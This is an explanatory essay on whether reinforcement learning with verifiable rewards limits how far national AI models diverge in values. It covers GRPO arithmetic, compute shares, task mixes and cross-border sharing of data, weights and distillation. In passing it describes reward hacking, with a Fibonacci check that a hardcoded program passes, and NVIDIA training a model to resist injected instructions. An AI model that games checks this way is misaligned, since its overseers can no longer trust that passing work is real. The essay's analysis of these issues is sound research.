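# Verifiable-reward reinforcement learning and the limits of value divergence between national AI models

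## What does the argument claim?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The model tries tasks, a program checks the results, and successful attempts become more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and computer code, where a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. As RLVR has spread, many governments have begun to want AI models that reflect their country's values. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems and so keep control over them. A sovereign model is one that a country or institution builds or adapts to have that control. But if most of the training that makes a model capable is the same across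 countries, training in national values may be only a small addition, and there may be a limit to how far national models can diverge.

Suppose a Chinese lab and a French lab both train a model on the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" Both use the same short program to extract the final answer and compare it with 77. Each lab then separately trains its model to answer the political question of whether China is an autocracy. The Chinese lab, which has to follow a national rule on socialist values, writes example answers that describe China as a democracy. The French lab writes examples that call it an autocracy.

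Researchers have tried something close to the Chinese half of this case by retraining a model on 64,000 state-scripted examples and asking it whether China is an autocracy (Fortune, 2026). The baseline model had said that it is, but the retrained model described China as democratic and cited the Communist Party's concept of "people's democracy". The two labs can therefore make their models disagree about China. It is much less clear how far the models would differ in their dispositions, meaning stable tendencies in behaviour across many situations, such as whether a model states guesses as fact.

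National models that share dispositions may also fail in the same way. If they do, a country that keeps a domestic model as insurance against the faults of a foreign one would be less protected than it expects.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model. Labs now often use the same method to train the model further on more specialised text, a stage Raschka calls mid-training in *The State Of LLMs 2025*. All later training is post-training.

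Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) writes the SFT objective as raising log π(y|x), the log-probability that the model π gives to the example answer y when the instruction is x. The next stage is preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question. People or a judging model preferred one answer in each pair, and the model learns to favour answers like it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known version.

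Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, describes RLVR as the major new stage that labs added to the sequence during 2025. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, define it as training against signals that a computer can check automatically, instead of a model of human preferences.

Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, apply the same techniques in different orders. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its current recipe in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) as SFT, then reinforcement learning, together with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model assesses the output of the model being trained, and that model learns from the assessment. Value-specific training, meaning any step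 whose purpose is to set what a model says or does on moral, political or cultural matters, can take place at several of these stages. Its position matters because RLVR cannot erode political training that a lab does afterwards.

### One step of RLVR

Many labs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. DeepSeek introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *OR Else* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek later applied it at larger scale to its reasoning model R1.

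Take the prime-number question again and let the model produce eight rollouts, a rollout being one complete attempt. Two of them end in 77. The other six go wrong: some leave out 2 and arrive at 75, and others count 1 as a prime and arrive at 78. The checker gives each correct rollout a score of 1 and each wrong one a score of 0, so the group's mean is 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for each correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one. The standard formula, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

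advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation here is about 0.43, which gives advantages of roughly +1.73 for the two correct rollouts and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the tokens in the correct rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight rollouts had been correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

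Two mechanisms keep the changes small. One is a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in a single update. The other is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference copy. In the iterative version in *DeepSeekMath*, the current model replaces the reference copy at the start of every round, so the penalty slows the model's drift without capping the total distance. This matters for any claim that RLVR leaves earlier training intact.

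The same arithmetic shows what a value-neutral reward would be. If a patriotic aside appears in one of the two correct rollouts and three of the six wrong ones, the pushes on it (before the division) are +0.75 and three times −0.25, which cancel. The reward is then statistically unrelated to the aside, and theorists can prove under idealised conditions that such a reward does not change how common the trait is, on average. If the aside appears in both correct rollouts and two of the wrong ones, the pushes add up to +1.0 and patriotic asides become more common, although nobody set out to reward them. This can happen by chance in one group of eight, but it becomes a problem for the argument if the correlation persists over many thousands of groups.

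GRPO works equally well with scores from a mathematics checker or from a reward model, which is a trained judge. The original version in *DeepSeekMath* uses a reward model, and a lab could train one to score political answers. Any limit on divergence between national models therefore has to come from what labs choose to reward.

### The premises

The argument has five steps, the last of which is its conclusion.

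1. Most of the compute that labs spend on reinforcement learning goes to tasks that a program can check.
2. Labs in different countries share those tasks and checks.
3. The rewards are value-neutral.
4. Value-specific training is small and shallow.
5. More reinforcement learning therefore deepens what the models share, and national differences stay near the surface.

No single author appears to have made the whole argument. It is a reconstruction from claims held by different people, some of whom would probably reject the conclusion.

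Karpathy comes closest to supporting premise 4 on compute. He describes SFT and RLHF as thin, short stages, while RLVR allows much longer optimization and in 2025 used compute that labs had intended for pre-training. RLHF also covers tone, helpfulness and much else, so the political part must be smaller still. But Karpathy compares only amounts of computation and does not address how deeply each stage shapes a model's values, so his account supports the premise's word "small" and leaves "shallow" open. Lambert adds the qualification that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF.

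Raschka wrote in his review of 2025 that labs applied RLVR primarily to mathematics and code. In the more recent *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek similarly credits essentially all of its post-training gains to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks and practice environments, with no new optimization method. This is good evidence for premise 1, but it complicates premise 2, because DeepSeek builds these tasks with its own automated pipelines. If every lab does the same, labs share a kind of task but not the tasks themselves.

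Developers in several countries have used the method. Lambert's list of 2025 reports on reasoning models includes DeepSeek R1, Kimi 1.5 and Qwen 3 from China, Magistral from the French company Mistral, and Phi-4 Reasoning from Microsoft, and he describes the Qwen 3 recipe as similar to R1's. A shared recipe makes it more plausible that the models have similar dispositions, but it cannot prove that they do.

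Researchers mostly take premise 3 for granted. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) is typical. Its impact statement treats mathematics and code as areas where objective evaluators can check correctness, and predicts no immediate harm there beyond that of better language models in general. It also warns of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require) in areas without reliable ground truth.

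An objective check is not necessarily neutral, however. Lambert gives the example of a coding task that asks for a function to compute Fibonacci numbers and tests whether it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. A correct program would pass, but so would one that merely stored those three answers. The check is objective and has no political content, yet it would still reward a model for gaming it. Real test suites are larger, but a flaw of this kind would push a Chinese model and a French one in the same direction.

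Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also defend the idea that the builder's nationality hardly matters, but for a different reason. They hold, as quoted in Lawfare, that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Their claim concerns current techniques as a whole and a system far beyond today's models. It does not depend on how much reinforcement learning is devoted to mathematics, so evidence about mathematics training would do little to confirm or refute it.

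### Three meanings of "limit"

The conclusion that value divergence has a limit could mean dilution, preservation or convergence, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Dilution means that national training is a small share of all training. This can be partly measured by counting the processor hours, or the examples, that labs devote to political and cultural answers. But a share of compute may be a poor guide to influence. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that pre-training gives the model a token's worth of information for each token it produces, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs thousands or even millions of tokens before the check provides any information. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, so a rollout of 10,000 tokens can teach a model less than one sentence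 of a supervised fine-tuning example does. Brown, in a comment on an online forum, goes further and expects training on written principles to grow alongside reinforcement learning and to keep supplying most of the information that determines a model's parameters after pre-training. If Brown is right, premise 4 is close to the opposite of the truth.

Bits are also an imperfect measure of influence. Lambert points out that SFT usually passes over its data once or twice, while RLVR can make hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems, making behaviour that worked only occasionally in the base model reliable. Such a change may matter a great deal even though it needs little information. Settling the question of dilution would require measuring how each stage affects a model's behaviour, which compute figures alone cannot show.

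Preservation means that RLVR leaves a model's existing values unchanged. It can be tested by asking one model the same value questions before and after RLVR, with no other training in between. A forum post from July 2026, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, suggests that a model with firm values could keep them through RLVR, because the reasoning that produces its successful rollouts would express those values and the training would reinforce both together. One reply objects that a model's initial properties do not reliably survive reinforcement learning now, and will survive it less as labs scale it up. The post's author has since added a note telling readers to discount the argument, after a related prediction about Anthropic's model Claude failed. Neither side offers a controlled before-and-after measurement of political values.

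The strongest of the three claims is convergence, which means that RLVR adds the same dispositions to models everywhere. Testing it requires measuring whether several models that start out different, ideally from different countries, become more alike during RLVR. Similarity between finished models would be weaker evidence because it could predate any reinforcement learning. The models may have been pre-trained on much of the same text, and some labs train their models on the outputs of other labs' models.

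Preservation and convergence are also in tension, which is the most awkward point for the argument. If RLVR leaves every value exactly where it was, two models that disagreed about China before training will disagree just as much afterwards, however long the training runs. Step 5 follows only if the rewards are neutral towards some traits and not others. For instance, they might have no effect on opinions about autocracy but reinforce a readiness to guess; Tu and colleagues report that models tend to say "I don't know" less often after RLVR. This version of the argument is coherent, but its third premise becomes a claim about particular traits that has to be checked for each one.

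## How much reinforcement-learning compute goes to math, code and other checkable tasks?

Premise 1 is that most reinforcement-learning compute goes to tasks that a program can check, but almost no lab publishes the share. Some labs publish the total size of the reinforcement-learning stage or the number of prompts in each domain, which allows a rough estimate for a few models.

### The size of the stage

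*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the best-known figure, a reinforcement-learning budget that already exceeds 10% of the cost of pre-training. DeepSeek credits the model's reasoning scores to this spending and expects more of it to help further. Elsewhere, the report applies the 10% figure to all post-training, so the figure may include some supervised fine-tuning. The report does not break the spending down by task.

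Other developers are far above or below this level. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, reports that the coding company Cursor said post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the base model. The report is second-hand, and Cursor is a special case because it sells a coding tool.

Evon is at the other end of the range. The Indian company Gnani adapted this sovereign model from an NVIDIA model to work in English and eight Indian languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and about 17,205 for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is roughly 1.4% of all the compute listed, which excludes NVIDIA's earlier pre-training.

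*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run for Mellum 2, a coding model from the software company JetBrains. The run had 500 steps, with 256 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and at most 16,384 tokens per rollout. That makes about 2 million rollouts and at most 34 billion tokens, compared with 10.65 trillion tokens in pre-training. A token takes somewhat more compute in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, but the run still used less than 1% of the pre-training compute. For models like Evon and Mellum 2, premise 1 is about how a lab divides a very small part of its training.

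Outside estimates do not show how much reinforcement-learning compute goes to checkable tasks. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) used stock-market filings and model data to estimate the share of research and development compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models. Their estimates were 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu do not separate reinforcement learning from the other stages of the final runs, and they say that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute.

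Their method also shows why reinforcement learning's share of cost can exceed its share of computation. They assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training and SFT but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, and their appendix uses a lower range of 1–10%. If a lab's pre-training runs at 25% of peak speed and its reinforcement learning at 10%, a reinforcement-learning budget equal to 10% of the pre-training cost would buy 4% as many calculations. If DeepSeek's 10% refers to money, the share of computation could be well below 10%.

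There appears to be no public breakdown of how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google divide their reinforcement-learning compute among tasks. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say the labs are intent on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning, and attribute major recent gains to it. This suggests that the compute is growing, but not by how much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on reinforcement-learning scaling thin.

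### The published task mixes

JetBrains gives the fullest breakdown of its reinforcement-learning prompts. It trained two versions of Mellum 2, one that answers directly and one that reasons first, each on a pool of about 260,000 prompts. Code and mathematics make up 45% of the prompts for the direct version and 50% for the reasoning version. The rest cover tool use, instruction following, logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to the humanities.

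Programs can check nearly all of this. For example, a short script can test whether the output of an instruction-following task fits a required data format. Kojic and colleagues say they chose RLVR over human feedback because every prompt in their pool has an unambiguous programmatic check. That may be slightly overstated, since their checking system also includes a model that judges free-form answers. Mellum 2 still fits premise 1 closely if the premise is about checkable tasks, but only about halfway if it is about mathematics and code.

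NVIDIA's largest open model is harder to classify. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single reinforcement-learning stage that covers mathematics, code, science, software engineering, office work, search, safety, chat and several other kinds of task. NVIDIA calls the whole stage RLVR, although no simple program can decide which of two chat replies is better. NVIDIA does not publish each domain's share of the stage.

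NVIDIA then trained more than ten specialist models to serve as teachers in on-policy distillation. The company says it did this because every added domain leaves fewer samples for the others in each training batch. It scored the software-engineering teacher with hidden tests, while the chat teacher went through several rounds of RLHF with a judging model. The compute is therefore spread over the mixed stage, the teachers and the final distillation, and NVIDIA does not report how much went to each.

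DeepSeek also merged reasoning, agent and human-alignment training into one reinforcement-learning stage for DeepSeek-V3.2, because training in separate stages can make a model lose earlier skills. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or code editor.) Fixed rules score the reasoning and agent tasks, and a judging model scores general tasks using a rubric written for each prompt.

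Before this stage, DeepSeek trained specialist models with large-scale reinforcement learning and used their outputs as training data for the final model. Six of the domains were mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, which are mostly checkable. The training also covered writing and general question-answering. DeepSeek gives counts only for the agent tasks, of which there are about 85,000.

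The following table compares these mixes with those of Evon and of A.X K2, a Korean sovereign model that SK Telecom describes in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Source | Model and developer | Tasks in reinforcement learning | Published shares of prompts or tasks | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojic and colleagues | Mellum 2, JetBrains | Code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, puzzles, knowledge | Code 22%, mathematics 23–28%, tool use 12–14%, instruction following 19–21%, puzzles 13%, knowledge 4–9% | Programs, plus a judging model for free-form answers |
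| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA | Mathematics, code, science, agent tasks, office work, safety, chat and others | None | Programs and judging models |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek | Reasoning, agent tasks, human alignment | Within agent tasks only: search 59%, software repair 29%, code interpreter 7%, general 5% | Rules for most reasoning and agent tasks, rubrics for general ones |
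| Raj and colleagues | Evon, Gnani | Mathematics, structured output, workplace tools, multiple choice | None | Programs |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | A.X K2, SK Telecom | Instruction following, human preference, tool use, safety | None | Programs and judging models |

### The Korean counterexample

SK Telecom trained A.X K2, a 688-billion-parameter model, from scratch as part of the South Korean government's sovereign AI project, with the stated aim of reducing reliance on foreign systems. The model's reinforcement learning has no mathematics or coding group.

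SK Telecom's engineers give a technical reason, arguing that instruction following, human preference, tool use and safety are, unlike mathematics and coding, particularly well suited to on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own fresh attempts. This training can directly change behaviour that appears only when the model writes its own answers. The engineers also found that when they trained one capability alone, the model often learned to exploit that capability's reward and got worse at the capabilities left out. They therefore train several capabilities together in each stage and add safety in the later stages.

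The four groups use different kinds of reward:

- For instruction following, programs check explicit constraints such as length, format and required expressions.
- For human preference, a judging model compares the answer with a reference answer from a strong external model. It scores accuracy, completeness, clarity and helpfulness.
- For tool use, a program compares single tool calls with the correct calls. In longer tasks, a first check confirms that the model made valid calls at all, and a judging model then scores the result.
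- For safety, a judging model rates how harmful the answers to hostile prompts are. The group also includes preference data and data on the model's identity, which a judging model scores against written rubrics.

The identity rubrics encode what SK Telecom calls the model's identity policy. Identity training usually teaches a model to state its name and maker. JetBrains, for example, repeated a small set of dialogues in SFT because early versions of Mellum 2 had described themselves as a Google product. SK Telecom's use of identity rubrics is very different from training a model in Korean political values, but it does show that a national developer already uses reinforcement learning to reward statements that a mathematics checker would not score. The same procedure would work with other rubrics.

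A.X K2's reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts in total, with 16 rollouts each, or about 1.6 million rollouts. SK Telecom applied no KL penalty, but the stage was small. Even if every rollout had run to 20,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the 8.2 trillion used in pre-training.

Mathematics and code entered A.X K2's training mainly in earlier stages, and make up about 1.3 million of the 9 million SFT examples. The model scored 97.1% on the 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the highest score among the eight open-weight models in SK Telecom's comparison. A lab can evidently build a model that is good at mathematics without devoting its own reinforcement learning to it.

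There are two reasons not to give this too much weight. First, SK Telecom generated part of its pre-training data with stronger open-source models. If other labs had trained those models with RLVR, A.X K2 could have picked up some of the same habits from that data, which would not be reflected in its own reinforcement-learning budget. Second, the choice seems to have hurt performance. On Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, A.X K2 scored 36%, while the six other models with published scores reached between 51% and 66%. SK Telecom attributes such gaps to its competitors' heavier agentic training and sees room to do more of it, which would bring its next model closer to the usual pattern.

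A.X K2 clearly contradicts the version of premise 1 limited to mathematics and code. It is uncertain whether it contradicts the broader version, because programs check the instruction-following group and part of the tool-use group, and SK Telecom does not say how large these groups are.

### Why prompt shares mislead

Even the detailed shares for Mellum 2 are shares of prompts, and a prompt can be cheap or expensive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) offers a standard approximation for the compute that GRPO uses:

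compute ≈ 10 × N × prompts × rollouts per prompt × tokens per rollout

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The 10 comes from generating a token, which takes about 2N calculations, running it through the reference copy, which takes another 2N, and updating the model, which takes 6N. Labs that drop the KL penalty, as JetBrains and SK Telecom did, need no reference copy and use 8N. Pre-training takes 6N per token. In each case the number of tokens matters as much as the number of prompts.

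Take a lab that trains on 1,000 mathematics prompts and 1,000 prompts about political values, with 16 rollouts for each. Suppose the model writes 20,000 tokens per mathematics rollout and 500 per answer on values:

- mathematics: 1,000 × 16 × 20,000 = 320 million tokens
- values: 1,000 × 16 × 500 = 8 million tokens

The prompts are split evenly between mathematics and values, but mathematics uses 40 times as much compute, almost 98% of the total. The lab would need 40,000 value prompts to use the same amount of compute on both.

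These lengths are illustrative, but the figure for mathematics is realistic. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 16,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, 27,000 on a set of olympiad-style questions and 42,000 on competitive programming problems. The figure for values is less certain, because a model that reasons at length before answering a political question might use 5,000 tokens, which would cut the ratio to 4 to 1.

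The gap also narrows when a model judges the answers, because judging uses compute that the formula omits. A program can compare two numbers with almost no compute. But if a judge as large as the model itself reads a 500-token answer and writes 2,000 tokens of assessment, the judging takes more compute than the training on that answer. With no reference copy, the ratio in the example then falls from 40 to 1 to about 18 to 1 in favor of mathematics.

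Filtering can instead reduce the share of checkable tasks in training. Many labs discard groups of rollouts that all receive the same score, since the model learns nothing from them. Pass-or-fail checks often produce these ties, while judging models, which give finer scores, rarely do. In an unreleased experiment, Gnani planned a mix of 70% judged prompts and 30% program-checked prompts. The filter removed 35–49% of the program-checked groups and none of the judged ones, so the model trained on a mix closer to 80:20. Raj and colleagues conclude that developers should measure the mix after filtering.

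JetBrains also discards tied groups, so its published shares describe the pool it drew prompts from and may differ from the mix that trained the model. It also did not use the whole pool. At 256 prompts per step, the direct version trained on 128,000 prompts. The reasoning version ran for only 100 steps and trained on 25,600 prompts, about a tenth of the pool.

Rollout length is probably the strongest of these effects for premise 1. Mathematics, code and agent tasks typically involve long chains of working, and they are also the tasks that programs check most easily. If half of a lab's prompts are judged and half are checked by programs, the lab could therefore spend most of its compute on the checked half. But a larger share of compute need not mean more influence on the model. DeepSeek's training formula averages over the tokens in each rollout, so a long rollout carries no more total weight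 than a short one.

### From mathematics to agent tasks

Raschka observed that labs applied RLVR mainly to mathematics and code in 2025. The balance has since moved towards agent tasks. DeepSeek's 85,000 agent tasks were an early sign, and NVIDIA says its whole post-training pipeline for Nemotron 3 Ultra focuses on agents.

*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, gives unusually clear figures for a small model, though they cover supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. In the first fine-tuning stage, science, mathematics and engineering supplied 82.7% of the tokens the model learned to produce, and agent tasks supplied 5.7%. By the third stage, agent tasks supplied 68.9%. The reinforcement learning that followed had a similar order, moving from human preferences to reasoning and then to agent tasks.

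Many agent tasks are as checkable as a mathematics problem. In software repair, the model receives a real program with a known fault, and its repair must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. JetBrains has the model work with a simulated calendar, email account and customer database, and a program then compares their final state with the correct one.

DeepSeek built 1,827 artificial environments on the principle that a task should be hard to solve but easy to verify. In one, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou in which no city, hotel or restaurant repeats. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a short program can check whether a given plan meets them.

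Office work is harder to check automatically. A program can open a spreadsheet and test a formula, but it cannot easily tell whether a report is well organised or a slide deck is fit to show a client. Boss Zhipin filters its office examples with rubrics and a judging model, and NVIDIA notes that such work must satisfy a human evaluator or a proxy judge. Search is partly checkable. DeepSeek's search tasks combine questions with verifiable answers and requests for help that a judging model scores against a rubric.

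For *Composer 2.5*, Cursor built more complex reinforcement-learning environments and also worked on the model's communication style and how much effort it puts into a task. Cursor says existing benchmarks do not capture these qualities well.

A program can also check a model's conduct. NVIDIA trained one of its teacher models to resist instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, such as a medical note or a support ticket. The program only has to check whether the model carried out the attacker's command. This reward is fully verifiable, and its whole purpose is to shape how the model behaves. The spread of checkable agent tasks therefore supports premise 1 but not premise 3, which says that the rewards are neutral.

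Agent tasks also raise the share of compute that goes to long rollouts. NVIDIA allowed its software-engineering teacher model up to 192,000 tokens and 200 turns per attempt. An attempt that long uses as many tokens as 384 answers of 500 tokens each. The move away from pure mathematics probably increases the checkable share of compute as long as software dominates agent training, but that share could fall if labs turn mainly to office work.

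### Which labs fit the premise

The evidence for the premise is strongest for JetBrains and Gnani, whose released models trained almost entirely on tasks with programmatic checks. Gnani matters more to the overall argument because its model, Evon, is a sovereign model and the premise still holds. The premise is very likely true for DeepSeek, because its checkable domains are numerous and produce long rollouts, and in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* it attributes its later gains to larger and more checkable sets of tasks. It is probably true for NVIDIA too, but this is a guess, because NVIDIA uses a mixture of safety, chat and specialist teachers and has not published the proportions.

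SK Telecom is an exception if the premise covers only mathematics and code, and may be one even if it covers all checkable tasks. A single exception matters here because the argument concludes that there is a limit on how far national models can diverge, which is a stronger claim than one about average practice. A.X K2 shows that a government-backed developer can choose a very different mix and still produce a competitive model. The premise is therefore best read as describing what most labs with published recipes now do. It cannot yet be confidently extended to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which probably spend the most on reinforcement learning.

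## Do labs in different countries train on the same tasks and checks?

Premise 2 is that labs in different countries share the tasks and checks they use for reinforcement learning. A lab can borrow foreign problem sets, answer-checking programs, training algorithms and their software, or the weights of a finished model (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Evidence of borrowed algorithms is the easiest to find, but a shared algorithm is weak evidence of what a model learns to do.

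### Problem sets

JetBrains, a European company, borrowed many of the training problems for its model Mellum 2. Kojic and colleagues took mathematics problems from the public training data of OLMo 3, an American model, and from NVIDIA's Nemotron releases, which also supplied the tool-use and instruction-following tasks. These three domains make up about 145,000 of the 260,500 prompts in the direct version's pool, or 56%. Another 13% came from reasoning-gym, a public library of about a hundred kinds of computer-generated puzzle. JetBrains wrote some coding tasks itself, in twelve languages, including debugging from an error report and fixing security holes.

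American data also goes to China. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a small model that two institutes in the Zhongguancun group trained from scratch. Its pre-training data included scientific papers converted to text by the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, as well as code and reasoning data from NVIDIA. This is weaker evidence for premise 2, because the borrowed material went into the earlier stages of training. The institutes experimented with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but they released the SFT version of the model.

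Two labs that start from the same pool of problems may train on different ones. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 150 studies and system reports and concluded that a problem's difficulty depends on the model. Suppose a strong model solves a problem in all eight rollouts and a weaker one solves it in three. A lab that discards groups of rollouts that all receive the same reward will drop the problem for the strong model and keep it for the weaker one. The stronger model will therefore learn mostly from the hardest problems in the pool.

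### Checking programs

Some problems come with a checker. Each kind of puzzle in reasoning-gym has its own checking program, so any lab that uses the library can apply the same test. For other tasks a lab may write its own checker, so two labs could use the same problem and reward different answers. Li and colleagues note that rule-based checkers sometimes reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. If the stored answer is 0.5, a checker that compares only the characters will reject 1/2, while one that compares the values will accept it.

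Labs also arrive at similar checks, with no sign that they share code. The Zhongguancun team scores a correct math answer 1 and a wrong one 0, and scores a program by the fraction of tests it passes. JetBrains uses the same fractional score for the coding tasks it wrote.

However, JetBrains also changed its model's behaviour directly by adjusting the reward. In an early run, the direct version of Mellum 2 began to reason aloud in its answers, often using words such as "wait" and "hmm". This version was meant to answer briefly, so Kojic and colleagues cut the reward for correct answers that contained many such words. Near the end of training, the average mathematics rollout contained 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. JetBrains had borrowed most of its mathematics problems but could still decide how much its model reasoned aloud, and it did so for reasons of product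 design, not nationality.

### Algorithms and software

GRPO has spread widely since DeepSeek introduced it. Li and colleagues find that GRPO-style training is one of the methods that recur across the Chinese, French and American reports Lambert lists and NVIDIA's report on Llama-Nemotron. JetBrains and the Zhongguancun institutes also use it.

Most developers modify the standard formula. JetBrains compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the prime-number example, where two of eight rollouts were correct, each correct rollout would have an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, and each wrong one 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. The standard formula gave +1.73 and −0.58. Both versions make the same two rollouts more likely and the other six less likely.

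Labs also use training software from other countries. JetBrains ran its reinforcement learning on NVIDIA's NeMo-RL, and the Zhongguancun team used another NVIDIA package, Megatron Core, for pre-training. Such tools make it easier to copy a whole training recipe, including its default settings.

It is less clear that the largest American labs use GRPO. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) expected them to keep using versions of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older OpenAI algorithm from which GRPO derives, and said that the labs' internal versions had moved well away from the public one. Their article dates from June 2025, and the review by Li and colleagues cannot settle which algorithm these labs use because it covers only public evidence. But PPO also works with either a checking program or a trained judge, so a difference in algorithm would weaken premise 2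 only slightly.

### Weights

A developer that starts from another lab's finished model inherits all of that lab's training, including any reinforcement learning. This is the most complete form of sharing, since both models were trained on the same tasks.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built with Imperial College London for legal, tax and journalistic work. The paper presents the model as a demonstration of sovereign AI, meaning an organisation's ability to build, deploy and govern its own AI. The model began as Qwen3.5-397B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The whole programme cost about $40 million, but the final training run cost less than $450,000, which suggests that many institutions could take this route.

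Chen and colleagues claim substantial control over the model and full control over their private data, but acknowledge that they have no control over the original model's training data. They also describe a version of the same Qwen model with realigned values, so a developer who borrows weights need not accept every value that comes with them.

India's Evon and South Korea's A.X K2 are both called "sovereign" models, but they differ in how much they inherit. Evon inherits all of NVIDIA's earlier training, while A.X K2 has its own weights and inherits only some text generated by other models.

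JetBrains based Mellum 2's architecture on Alibaba's Qwen3 but trained its weights from scratch. Copying the architecture, which sets how the model processes text, did not copy any of the behaviour that Alibaba's training produced, because that behaviour is stored in Qwen3's weights.

### Distillation

Distillation in its broad sense means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can spread habits between labs in different countries even if the labs have no tasks in common. Li and colleagues report that a student trained on a teacher's written reasoning can learn how the teacher breaks down problems, expresses uncertainty and decides when to stop, as well as its answers. If the teacher acquired these habits through reinforcement learning, the student can pick them up through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

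A teacher model's traits can pass to a student even through data that has no visible connection to those traits. In the original experiments, this hidden transfer largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Traits are therefore less likely to pass this way between an American model and an independently pre-trained Chinese one than through the visible style of the reasoning.

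Chinese researchers have documented several cases of using US models to train Chinese ones in their own papers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B. In another from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

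In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also allege that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

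The advisory names GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both of those models came out months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

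The scale of distillation matters more to premise 2 than its legality. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published papers prove that distillation happens but cannot show how much of a leading Chinese model's behaviour comes from it.

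Habits can also spread between models without deliberate distillation. JetBrains had not used any Google model to generate synthetic data, yet early versions of Mellum 2 described themselves as a Google product. The claim probably came from public text or someone else's dataset. Developers will find it hard to keep out such traits if they don't know the source.

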